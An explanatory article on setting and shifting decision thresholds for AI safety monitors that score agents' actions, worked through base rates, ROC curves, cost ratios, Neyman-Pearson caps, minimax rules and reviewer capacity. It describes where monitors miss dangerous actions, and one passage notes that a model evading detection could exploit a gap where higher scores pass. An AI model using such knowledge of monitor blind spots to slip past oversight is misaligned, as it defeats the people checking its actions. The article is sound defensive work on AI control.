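# Choosing and shifting decision thresholds for AI safety monitors when base rates and costs change

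## What a monitor's threshold does

An AI safety monitor scores a model's actions or outputs for danger while the model is in use. Monitors matter most for agents, AI models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending email or calling other software. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that developers run inside their own companies.

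A monitor scores each action, with higher scores for more suspicious actions. It flags every action that scores at or above the threshold and lets the rest pass. Lowering the threshold therefore flags more actions, both dangerous and harmless.

Whoever picks the threshold relies on beliefs about how often the model does something dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake is. Both can change when attackers find a new trick, a new model replaces the old one, or a company gives an agent access to its production database. It is then unclear whether the threshold should move, in which direction, and who should decide. Most disagreements about these questions depend on fairly simple arithmetic.

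### What follows an alert

An alert is one flagged action, whether or not the action was really dangerous. What happens next varies a good deal between systems.

Some monitors block the actions they flag. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks the riskier commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, after a false alarm the agent receives the refusal and the reason for it, tries again, and usually finds another route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user.

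Other monitors run alongside the agent and flag its actions for urgent review. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, describes a system that reads a model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. A flag means that someone should look at what the agent did, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing. Speed matters a lot because the action may already have finished by the time the flag appears, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a tool, built for the company's own research systems, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure doesn't include the time between the dangerous action and the decision.

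The slowest response is an audit after the fact, which can limit the damage and teach the developer something but can't prevent the conduct it finds. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions after they ended and passed suspicious ones to people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) later described a system with several layers, from probes of a model's internal activity up to human responders.

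The harm an error does depends on how the system responds to a flag. A false alarm from a blocking monitor interrupts harmless work, while one in an audit takes up an analyst's time. A miss by a blocking monitor lets through an action that the system could have prevented. A threshold that suits an audit may be far too low for blocking, so a company might reasonably set a separate, higher threshold for blocking on the same score.

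### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. The base rate, or the share of actions that are dangerous, is 0.01%. The monitor's scores for harmless actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and its scores for dangerous actions follow one with mean 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates the groups completely. There are several rules for choosing a threshold, but the example assumes one of 2.27 for now.

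The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags. Since the threshold of 2.27 lies 0.73 standard deviations below the dangerous mean, about 76.7% of dangerous actions score above it. The monitor catches about 77 of the 100 dangerous actions and misses about 23.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. About 1.16% of the 999,900 harmless actions each day score at or above the threshold of 2.27, so the monitor raises about 11,600 false alarms a day. The pair of rates that a threshold produces, here a true-positive rate of 76.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.16%, is the monitor's operating point.

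Precision is the share of alerts that are truly dangerous. Here it is 77 out of roughly 11,700, or about 0.7%. A reviewer would open some 150 alerts for each dangerous action found. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false-positive rate *f*:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A low false-positive rate does not guarantee that most alerts are correct, because that also depends on the base rate, *b* in this formula. People often overlook *b*, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, guards against it by computing precision at the base rate expected in deployment instead of the one in the test set.

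The gap between the two can be very large. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of systems that detect compromised or misbehaving agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, 16% to 86% of the samples were bad, and no evaluation varied that share. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki also trained a detector and calculated its performance with 2% of sessions attacked. Its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. By the formula above, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 80% on a test set where half the sessions were attacks.

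The example counts single actions, but people usually experience false alarms per task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that if each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one. At the example's rate of 1.16% per action, a harmless task of fifty actions would set off at least one alarm about 44% of the time. Scores within a task are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but a threshold with a low false alarm rate per action can still be quite disruptive over a whole task.

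### When dangerous actions become more common

Now suppose that dangerous actions rise tenfold, to 1,000 a day, and nobody touches the threshold.

| | 100 dangerous actions a day | 1,000 dangerous actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| False-positive rate | 1.16% | 1.16% |
| Dangerous actions caught | 77 | 767 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 23 | 233 |
| False alarms | 11,600 | 11,600 |
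| Precision | 0.7% | 6% |

The detection rate and the false-positive rate have not changed, because each describes only one of the two groups. The error burden, which is the number of misses and false alarms in a period, has changed considerably because ten times as many dangerous actions now get through. Precision has gone up about ninefold, so the people reading the alerts may well think the monitor has improved. The total number of alerts rises by only about 6%, so it is also a poor guide to the increase in misses.

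All this assumes that the new dangerous actions score like the old ones and that harmless actions have not changed. These assumptions are standard when only the base rate changes, but they can fail. When Abbasi and colleagues held the threshold and the 2% attack rate fixed and varied only the share of harmless sessions that closely resembled attacks, precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

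The operator can choose other operating points by moving the threshold. These are some of the options in the original example, with 100 dangerous actions a day:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 50.0% | 0.13% | 50 | 1,350 |
| 2.27 | 76.7% | 1.16% | 77 | 11,600 |
| 2.00 | 84.1% | 2.28% | 84 | 22,700 |
| 1.50 | 93.3% | 6.68% | 93 | 66,800 |

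As the threshold falls, each additional catch brings more false alarms. Lowering it from 2.27 to 2.00 adds about 1,500 false alarms for each additional dangerous action caught, and lowering it from 2.00 to 1.50 adds about 4,800. If there were 1,000 dangerous actions a day instead of 100, lowering the same monitor's threshold from 2.27 to 2.00 would add only about 150 false alarms per additional catch.

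A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, and it does not show the base rate.

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUC or AUROC). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses, 1 for a perfect monitor, and about 0.983 in the worked example.

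The area under the curve is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on how common errors are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect faulty tool calls by language models, uses it for this reason, since the models it compares make errors at different rates. But an operator cannot use the area to set a threshold, because it does not account for the base rate or costs. It also averages over the entire curve, including thresholds nobody would use. Half of the horizontal axis covers false-positive rates above 50%, which in the example would mean more than 500,000 false alarms a day.

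Two monitors with the same area under the ROC curve can therefore catch quite different numbers of dangerous actions at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the dangerous scores in the example were bunched more tightly, with a mean of 2.37 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The area would still be 0.983, but at a threshold of 2.27, with the same 11,600 false alarms, the monitor would catch only 58 of the 100 dangerous actions instead of 77.

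Real monitors can also miss many cases at their chosen threshold despite a high area under the curve. Gao tested several that use activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. One combined a probe with the visible text to spot high-stakes requests. It had an area of 0.957 but detected only 64% of those requests at a threshold meant to allow a 5% false-alarm rate. Another had an area of 0.922 on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent. At its own 5% threshold, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, a failure that an operator could not have seen from the area alone. Gao treats this second result with caution because the test plan called for at least 40 such cases and each case pooled ten attempts at the same task.

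The same problem occurs in other fields. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on tools that predict violence by defendants, estimates that when a tool has an area under the ROC curve of 0.70, about 70% of its "high-risk" flags are correct if half the people go on to commit violence, but only about 10% are if 3% do. *Calibrating multiplex serology for Helicobacter pylori*, on blood tests for a stomach bacterium, warns that the area can mislead when two ROC curves cross. One test is then better at low false-positive rates and the other at high ones, but the areas don't show which test is better at which rates.

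### A new threshold or a better monitor

Changing a monitor's threshold moves its operating point along its existing ROC curve. A change that reduces misses therefore increases false alarms or, at best, leaves their number the same. A better monitor, whose curve lies above the old one, can reduce both kinds of error at once.

In the example, suppose that engineers give the monitor more information and the mean score of dangerous actions rises from 3 to 4. With the threshold still at 2.27, the monitor now catches 96 of the 100 dangerous actions, with the same 11,600 false alarms. Alternatively, the company could raise the threshold to 3.27. It would then catch 77 as before, but with about 540 false alarms a day. No threshold on the old curve comes close to that. (The area under the curve rises only from 0.983 to 0.998, which gives little hint of a twentyfold cut in false alarms.)

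It is often hard to tell from published figures whether a change has only shifted a monitor's threshold or has made the monitor better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a fast first stage, which Anthropic told to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions. With both stages, the false-positive rate was 0.4% and the miss rate 17%. Raising the first stage's threshold would also have lowered false positives and increased misses, so the useful comparison is with the first stage alone at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. If its scores for harmless and dangerous actions followed bell curves of equal width, as in the worked example, it would have caught about 59% of dangerous actions, compared with 83% for the full system.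 The second stage therefore probably does make the system better at telling the two apart. However, this estimate depends on the assumption about the scores, and Anthropic measured the miss rates on only 52 real dangerous actions.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the same classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Extra context should produce a better monitor, but a lower threshold would also have reduced the misses. Anthropic did not publish the false-positive rate before and after the change, so it is harder to tell whether the monitor itself improved.

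## Three rules for setting a threshold, and how each responds to change

The threshold of 2.27 in the worked example is based on the judgement that missing one dangerous action is as bad as raising 1,000 false alarms. An operator who would rather not put a number on that comparison could instead cap the false-positive rate, or pick the threshold that does least badly in the worst case. On an ordinary day, the 1,000-to-1 weighting and a 1% cap give nearly the same threshold, but they no longer do after a surge in dangerous actions. The worst-case rule gives an extreme threshold on any day.

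### Weighing misses against false alarms

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more probable that score is for a dangerous action than for a harmless one. In the example, it is exactly 1 at a score of 1.50, about 10 at 2.27, and about 90 at 3.00.

Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to 1 overall, but a score of 2.27 is ten times as probable for a dangerous action as for a harmless one. Among actions with this score, harmless ones therefore outnumber dangerous ones by about 1,000 to 1, and flagging them all would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each dangerous action caught. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should be indifferent between flagging these actions and letting them pass. Flagging is worthwhile only for higher scores.

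The same reasoning works for any base rate *b* and cost ratio *C*, where *C* is the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. The operator should flag an action when:

likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − *b*) / *b*) / *C*

This follows from a more general principle in Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. That prediction is often not the most probable one. For example, almost every action that scores 2.27 is harmless, but a company with a cost ratio of 1,000 should still be willing to flag it.

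In the tenfold surge, there are 1,000 dangerous actions a day, and harmless actions outnumber them only 999 to 1. The required likelihood ratio therefore falls from about 10 to about 1, and the best threshold falls from 2.27 to 1.50.

| During the surge, per day | Threshold left at 2.27 | Threshold lowered to 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 233 | 67 |
| False alarms | 11,600 | 66,700 |
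| All alerts | 12,400 | 67,700 |
| Total cost, in false alarms | 244,000 | 134,000 |

Lowering the threshold multiplies the number of alerts by more than five and still nearly halves the total cost.

A tenfold rise in the cost ratio would have the same effect. If a company gives its agents access to a production database and a miss becomes ten times as costly, the best threshold again falls to about 1.50, even though the agents are behaving as before. If the base rate rose tenfold while the cost ratio fell tenfold, the threshold should stay the same. The threshold also moves fairly gradually. In the example, each doubling of the base rate or the cost ratio lowers it by about 0.23, and each tenfold rise by about 0.77.

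### The best point on the ROC curve

When an operator lowers a threshold very slightly, the detection rate and the false-positive rate both rise. The rise in the detection rate divided by the rise in the false-positive rate is the slope of the ROC curve at that point, which equals the likelihood ratio of the score at the threshold. Cost is therefore lowest where the slope equals ((1 − *b*) / *b*) / *C*.

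*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 while working on the detection of electronic signals. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show how to find the best operating point on an ROC plot. All operating points on a line with the required slope have the same expected cost. Parallel lines nearer the top left corner have lower expected costs, so the best operating point is on the line closest to that corner that still touches the ROC curve. In one of their examples, harmless cases outnumber fraudulent ones by five to one. If both errors cost the same, the lines have a slope of 5, and the best point is near the curve's steep left end, where there are few false alarms. If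 missing a fraud costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5 and the best point is much further to the right.

Provost and Fawcett mainly warn that a change in conditions can also change which monitor is best. The alternative monitor described earlier, whose scores for dangerous actions are tightly bunched, did worse than the original at a threshold of 2.27. At 1.50, it catches 96% of dangerous actions while the original catches 93%, with the same false alarms. A company that owned both might therefore want to switch monitors during the surge as well as lower the threshold. Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping every classifier that would be best under some combination of costs and base rates, and choosing among them once the actual costs and base rates are known.

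### The cost ratio behind a threshold

A company's choice of threshold implies a cost ratio, even if the company has never written one down. If *p* is the precision of the alerts just above the threshold, the implied cost ratio is (1 − *p*) / *p*. Swets and colleagues discuss radiologists who act when the probability of breast cancer reaches 5%. By this formula, they treat a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting at 2% would imply a ratio of 49. In their illustration, moving from 5% to 2% finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and flags 30 more of every 100 women without cancer.

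The cost ratio depends on the precision of alerts just above the threshold. The precision of all alerts gives too low a ratio because it includes actions that scored far above the threshold. In the worked example, only about 0.1% of the alerts just above 2.27 are correct, which gives the true ratio of 1,000, whereas the figure for all alerts, about 0.7%, would give a ratio of 150.

If the company leaves its threshold at 2.27 during the surge, the precision of the alerts just above it rises to about 1%, and the implied cost ratio drops to about 100. The company is then acting as though a miss were a tenth as serious as before. That may be deliberate, but more likely nobody has redone the calculation.

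Measuring this precision can take a lot of work. At a cost ratio of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 alerts from just above the best threshold would contain about one dangerous action on average, and often none. A company could reduce the uncertainty by reviewing a wider band of scores, but this would include alerts further from the threshold.

### Measuring costs and updating probabilities

Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan's example is a data set on German loan applicants that came with a table of costs: 5 for lending to a customer who defaults, 1 for rejecting a customer who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a bank that rejects an applicant has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for rejection should be equal. Whoever drew up the table counted the lost profit as a cost when the bank rejects a good customer, but forgot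 to count the profit as a benefit when the bank lends to one.

For a monitor, the cost of a miss should be how much worse it is to miss a dangerous action than to catch it, after counting the reviewer's time that catching it takes. The cost of a false alarm should be how much worse it is to flag a harmless action than to let it pass.

The costs can also differ from one action to the next. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 transaction if it is above about 2%. A company could similarly use a lower threshold when an agent tries to delete backups than when it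 reads a public web page.

Some monitors report a probability instead of a raw score, and that probability is correct only for one base rate. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting it to a new base rate, assuming that dangerous and harmless actions each look the same as before. In terms of odds, the adjustment is a single multiplication. If the base-rate odds rise tenfold, so do the odds that a given action is dangerous.

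Suppose engineers trained the monitor in the example on a data set in which half the actions were dangerous. The monitor would report a probability of 91% for an action that scores 2.27. The correct probability is about 0.1% on an ordinary day and about 1% in the surge. The company can convert the reported probabilities to the correct ones and always flag at 0.1%, or it can leave them unchanged and lower its threshold from 91% to 50% when the surge begins. If it did both, it would count the surge twice.

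### When the costs and the base rate are guesses

The inputs to the cost-weighted rule are often guesses. Nobody has good figures for how often a model will attempt sabotage, and people will disagree about how bad a successful attempt would be. Provost and Fawcett describe a similar problem in fraud detection, where the amount of fraud changes monthly and costs change with staffing.

When costs are uncertain, an operator can work with ranges. If harmless cases outnumber fraudulent ones by five to one, a false alarm costs between $10 and $20, and a missed fraud costs between $200 and $250, then the required ROC slope lies between 1/5 and 1/2. If one classifier is best throughout that range, the uncertainty affects only its exact threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) similarly recommends scoring classifiers over a bounded range of thresholds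 when the operator can narrow down the relevant ones.

In the worked example, a cost ratio between 300 and 3,000 puts the best threshold between 2.67 and 1.90 on an ordinary day. That range is wide, but a mistake within it does limited harm. Even a tenfold error in the base rate, which would mean using a threshold of 1.50 on an ordinary day or 2.27 in the surge, only about doubles the total cost.

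Another, more philosophical reply comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. He argued that studying which decision rules are admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in some, leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, concluded that these probabilities are central to statistics. On this view, an operator who refuses to estimate the base rate still acts as if it had some value, and would do better to choose that value openly.

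These replies are less convincing when a single miss could be catastrophic. The cost ratio might then be a million as easily as a thousand, and a ratio of a million would put the threshold near 0 on an ordinary day. The monitor would then flag about half of all harmless actions. The rule also treats each additional miss as equally bad, which may be wrong if one successful act of sabotage makes the next one easier.

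### Capping the false-positive rate

Another rule is to set a limit on false alarms and catch as many dangerous actions as possible within it. Neyman and Pearson developed the theory in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They doubted that a statistical test could show whether a particular hypothesis was true, so they looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not go wrong too often in the long run.

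Neyman and Pearson recognised that such rules involve two kinds of error, and compared the problem to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, and on how dangerous a released criminal would be. They thought mathematics could show how to control the two errors, but that the investigator had to decide how to balance them.

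The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that, among all monitoring rules with a given false-positive rate, the one with the highest detection rate flags the actions whose likelihood ratio is above some cut-off *k*.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has the same false-positive rate. Setting aside the actions both rules flag leaves one group that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags and another that only the rival flags. Because the false-positive rates are equal, both groups contain the same share of all harmless actions. Every action in the first group has a likelihood ratio of at least *k*, so the group's share of all dangerous actions is at least *k* times its share of harmless ones. Every action in the rival's group has a ratio below *k*, so that group's share of all dangerous actions is at most *k* times its share of harmless ones. The rival therefore can't catch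 more dangerous actions than the likelihood-ratio rule.

Neyman and Pearson showed that the choice of rule makes a practical difference. In one example, they tested whether the spread of measurements was larger than expected, using a sample of five, a known average and a 1% false-positive rate. When the true standard deviation is twice the expected one, a test based on the ordinary sample variance misses the change 49% of the time, while the best test, which uses the known average, misses it 42% of the time.

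In the worked example, the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, so the lemma's rule is a simple threshold on the score. Capping the false-positive rate at 1% sets that threshold at 2.33. The monitor then catches 75 of the 100 dangerous actions and raises about 10,000 false alarms a day, nearly the same result as under the cost-weighted rule.

To find this threshold, the operator only needs to know how harmless actions score, and any company running agents has plenty of harmless actions to score. The operator doesn't need to estimate the base rate or the cost ratio, or know what dangerous actions look like. Neyman and Pearson proved that when the alternatives are bell curves of the same width with higher means, a single threshold is best against all of them. If dangerous actions in the example had a mean of 2 or 4 instead of 3, the best threshold under a 1% cap would still be 2.33,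 although the detection rate would change a lot.

However, when different kinds of danger show up in different signals, as data theft and sabotage might, no single rule is best against all of them, and the operator has to compromise. The false-positive cap also holds only if scores for harmless cases don't rise. If they all rose by 0.1, the same threshold would produce a false-positive rate of about 1.3%.

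### The case against a fixed cap

The cap does not depend on the base rate, which becomes a problem in a surge. With 1,000 dangerous actions a day, the threshold stays at 2.33 and the monitor misses 250 of them, compared with 67 under the cost-weighted rule. The implied cost ratio falls from about 840 to about 84. If dangerous actions were one in a million, the same cap would imply a ratio of about 84,000. A company's view of how bad a miss is would probably not change this much with the base rate.

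Statisticians have long made this objection. *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977) quotes Bruno de Finetti, who called it "quite untenable" to fix an error rate at a value such as 1% or 5% regardless of the circumstances. Savage called almost all tests of this general type "ill-founded". More recently, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) used signal detection theory to argue that nobody can decide where to put a threshold without information about base rates.

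Neyman-Pearson theory doesn't prescribe 1%, 5% or any other level. Neyman wrote only of reducing the more important error to "some acceptable low level". He considered the definition of success subjective and outside mathematics, and thought the choice of which error to guard against depends on the circumstances and the researcher's attitudes. An operator can therefore follow Neyman and Pearson and still change the cap on that error when conditions change.

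A different criticism of the theory hardly applies to monitors, because blocking or passing a million actions a day is much closer to factory inspection than to scientific research. According to Birnbaum (1977), statisticians including Fisher, Cox and Tukey thought the idea of a "decision" was out of place in research, where people want to know how strong the evidence is. Birnbaum contrasted this with acceptance sampling, in which a factory literally accepts or rejects batches of goods.

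A cap therefore seems reasonable when the operator has no useful estimate of the base rate, or when it serves as a promise to users about how often the monitor will interrupt them. Keeping the same cap is harder to defend once the company knows it is in a surge.

In Neyman's account, the researcher first limits the more important error and then makes the other as rare as possible. For a safety monitor, the more important error is usually a miss, so following him might mean capping the miss rate rather than the false alarm rate. A 5% cap would put the example's threshold at 1.36 and produce about 88,000 false alarms a day. That threshold doesn't change with the base rate either, and setting it requires a good sample of dangerous actions, which is much harder to get than a sample of safe ones.

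### Combining two monitors on a budget

The Neyman-Pearson lemma is also useful to a company with more than one monitor. Suppose the example's scores come from a cheap probe, and a slower, more expensive monitor reads the agent's full transcript. The second monitor's scores have a mean of 0 for harmless actions and 2 for dangerous ones, again with a standard deviation of 1. If the two monitors make independent mistakes, the company can multiply their likelihood ratios and flag every action whose product is at least 10.

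An action that scores 2.00 on the probe would previously have passed, but now triggers an alert if it scores at least 1.40 on the second monitor. An action that scores 2.50 on the probe passes if it scores below 0.65 on the second monitor. Running both monitors on every action reduces misses from 23 to about 12 a day and false alarms from 11,600 to about 7,300.

A million calls a day to the expensive second monitor may cost too much. The company could instead pass every action that scores below 1.0 on the probe, flag every action that scores 3.5 or more, and call the second monitor only for those in between, about 16% of actions. At worst, this adds two or three misses and about 230 false alarms a day compared with running both monitors on everything.

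Money spent on the second monitor isn't available for human review, so the operator has to choose the band and the cut-off together. With only a few monitors, a computer can try many possible bands, find the best likelihood-ratio cut-off the remaining money can pay for in each case, and keep the combination that catches the largest number of dangerous actions.

The weak point is the likelihood ratios, which the operator has to estimate from test data. Two monitors that read the same transcript will probably make some of the same mistakes, and multiplying their ratios would then overstate the evidence. The estimates can also produce a rule that flags a moderately high score but passes a higher one, though this can happen even when the estimates are perfect. For the alternative monitor with the tightly bunched dangerous scores, the likelihood ratio starts to fall at high scores, so applying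 the lemma strictly on an ordinary day would pass everything above about 4.35.

A model trying to avoid detection might learn to exploit such a gap. It is probably wiser to require that a higher score never makes a flag less likely, even if that slightly lowers the detection rate on the test data.

### Preparing for the worst case

The minimax rule is for an operator who wants protection whatever the base rate turns out to be. For each threshold, the operator works out the expected cost at the worst possible base rate, then picks the threshold where that cost is lowest. According to Neyman, he and Pearson devised the procedure for situations where errors cause losses and someone may want to limit the largest loss. Abraham Wald later named it.

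The expected cost per action would be the miss rate times the cost ratio if every action were dangerous, and the false-positive rate if every action were harmless. Any base rate gives a weighted average of these two costs, so the worst case is the larger one. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss cost and increases the false-positive cost, so the minimax threshold is where the two are equal.

With a cost ratio of 1,000, that point in the example is −0.24. The monitor would flag about 59.5% of harmless actions and miss about 0.06% of dangerous ones. This table compares the three rules, with costs again measured in false alarms:

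| Rule | Threshold, ordinary day | Threshold, surge | Misses, ordinary day | Misses, surge | Daily cost, ordinary day | Daily cost, surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-weighted | 2.27 | 1.50 | 23 | 67 | 35,000 | 134,000 |
| 1% false-positive cap | 2.33 | 2.33 | 25 | 250 | 35,000 | 260,000 |
| Minimax | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 595,000 | 595,000 |

The minimax rule guarantees the same cost in both conditions, but on an ordinary day that cost is about 17 times that of the other two rules. A cost-weighted operator would choose a threshold of −0.24 only if about 16% of all actions were dangerous, or more than 150,000 a day. Few companies would keep running an agent that behaved like that, so the threshold suits a situation that should never arise. De Finetti included minimax in his "quite untenable" remark, and Savage also listed it among ill-founded devices. Neyman replied that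 he and Pearson had never tried to impose it on anyone as a principle.

A more practical defence is to limit the range of base rates considered. If the operator is confident that the base rate lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, the worst case is 0.1% and the minimax threshold becomes 1.50. This threshold would cost about 73,500 on an ordinary day instead of 35,000, which is expensive but no longer absurd.

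The operator could also minimise the largest regret, where regret is the gap between the actual cost and the lowest possible cost under the same conditions. If the only cases considered are the ordinary day and the surge, this gives a threshold of about 1.77, which costs about 14,000 a day more than the best threshold for each case. This may be a sensible temporary setting for a company that suspects a surge but can't yet tell whether one has begun.

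Worst-case reasoning is also more appealing when an adversary chooses how often to attack, because an attacker who knows the threshold was set for infrequent attacks has a reason to attack often. Even then, the attacker's resources and the risk of discovery put some upper bound on the base rate, which the operator can use when setting the threshold.

### When reviewers can only read 12,000 alerts

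So far the operator has been free to choose any threshold. In practice, people have to read the alerts, and a team can properly examine only a limited number each day. Suppose this review capacity is 12,000 alerts a day.

On an ordinary day, the team's capacity doesn't constrain the threshold, because the ideal is 2.27 and the team could keep up with any threshold down to about 2.26. In the surge, the ideal threshold falls to 1.50, which would produce 67,700 alerts. The lowest threshold the team can handle rises slightly, to about 2.28, because the extra dangerous actions produce more alerts. At 2.28 the monitor misses about 236 dangerous actions a day, slightly more than if the threshold had stayed the same.

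Provost and Fawcett analyse this problem for a workforce that can process a fixed number of cases, *K*. The best policy is to give it the *K* cases most likely to be positive. They add that a change in the total number of cases alone can alter the best choice. Suppose the company's agents double their activity to 2,000,000 actions a day, with the same base rate of 0.01%. The ideal threshold is still 2.27, but the lowest feasible one is now about 2.52. The monitor would miss about 63 of the 200 dangerous actions, instead of 47 at the ideal threshold.

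Economists would describe the shortage with a shadow price, the value of one more unit of something scarce. Let *λ* be the value of one more review slot, measured in false alarms. Each alert uses a slot that another alert could have had. A false alarm therefore effectively costs 1 + *λ* instead of 1. Catching a dangerous action uses a slot too, so the net saving is *C* − *λ* instead of *C*. The rule becomes:

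likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (1 + *λ*) / (*C* − *λ*)

When the team has time to spare, *λ* is zero and this is the ordinary cost-weighted rule. In the surge, about 1.03% of the alerts scoring just above 2.28 are correct. Reviewing one more of them would have that chance of preventing a miss, an expected benefit equal to the cost of about 10.3 false alarms, and a 99% chance of turning up a false alarm. The shadow price is the expected benefit minus the expected cost of the false alarm, or about 9.4. This raises the effective cost of a false alarm from 1 to 10.4 and lowers the cost ratio that the company can act on from 1,000 to about 96.

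This makes implied cost ratios harder to interpret. An outsider who found that a company's threshold implied a ratio of about 100 could not tell whether the company gave little weight to misses or had too few reviewers.

Managers can also use the shadow price to estimate roughly what more staff would be worth. An extra reviewer who could read 100 alerts a day would catch about one more dangerous action each day during the surge, but would add almost nothing on an ordinary day, when the limit isn't binding. Provost and Fawcett note that companies usually can't expand a workforce quickly, so a company that expects surges would need to arrange spare capacity beforehand or find another way to handle the alerts nobody has time to read.

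### Separate thresholds for review and blocking

One alternative is to block the most suspicious actions without waiting for a reviewer. Medicine has a standard model for this kind of choice. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derive two threshold probabilities of disease for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat straight away. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test and act on the result in between. Swets and colleagues also mention setting two or three thresholds on one scale when several graded actions are available.

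For a monitor, the three choices are to pass an action, send it for review, or block it. Suppose that a review costs 1 unit, wrongly blocking a harmless action costs 20, and letting a dangerous action through costs 1,000. Reviewers look at the action before it runs and recognise 90% of dangerous ones. For an action with probability *p* of being dangerous, the expected costs are:

- pass: 1,000*p*
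- review: 1 + 100*p*
- block: 20 × (1 − *p*)

Review is cheaper than passing once *p* exceeds about 0.11%, and blocking is cheaper than review once *p* exceeds about 16%. No single threshold could serve both purposes, because the two choices involve different costs. On the example's scale of scores, they work out as follows:

| | Review from | Block from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2.30 | 4.01 |
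| Surge, with enough reviewers | 1.54 | 3.25 |
| Surge, with at most 12,000 reviews a day | 2.23 | 3.07 |

With enough reviewers, the company would lower both thresholds by the same amount in the surge and need about 62,000 reviews a day. When it can manage only 12,000, each review has a shadow price of about 7 on top of its ordinary cost, and the company should save reviews by moving the two thresholds in opposite directions. It raises the review threshold from 1.54 to 2.23, which lets more of the mildly suspicious actions pass, and lowers the blocking threshold from 3.25 to 3.07, which blocks more of the most suspicious actions without review.

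If reviewers often see an action only after it has finished, and so prevent half of the harm instead of 90%, review becomes less useful compared with both allowing and blocking. On an ordinary day, the review threshold would rise from 2.30 to 2.50 and the blocking threshold would fall from 4.01 to 3.48.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a wrongful block costs 20 times as much as a review. For a coding agent that usually finds another route after a refusal, a wrongful block may cost less than a few minutes of a person's time. In that case, human review before the action is never worthwhile in this model, and the company should block everything above a single threshold.

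## Telling whether the base rate, the costs or the monitor has changed

The rules for setting a threshold assume that the base rate, the costs and the monitor's error rates are known, but a company can't observe most of these directly. It sees the monitor's scores and alerts. Suppose the monitor in the example raises 12,360 alerts one day instead of the usual 11,680.

A tenfold surge in dangerous actions would explain the extra alerts. So would a false-positive rate that drifted from 1.16% to 1.23%, perhaps because a new model phrases its commands slightly differently, or simply 6% more traffic. Hospitals faced a similar puzzle in 2020, when sepsis alarms rose as the pandemic changed their mix of patients. The right response depends on the cause:

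| | Actions scoring above 0 | Alerts (2.27 or more) | Actions scoring 4.00 or more | Best threshold |
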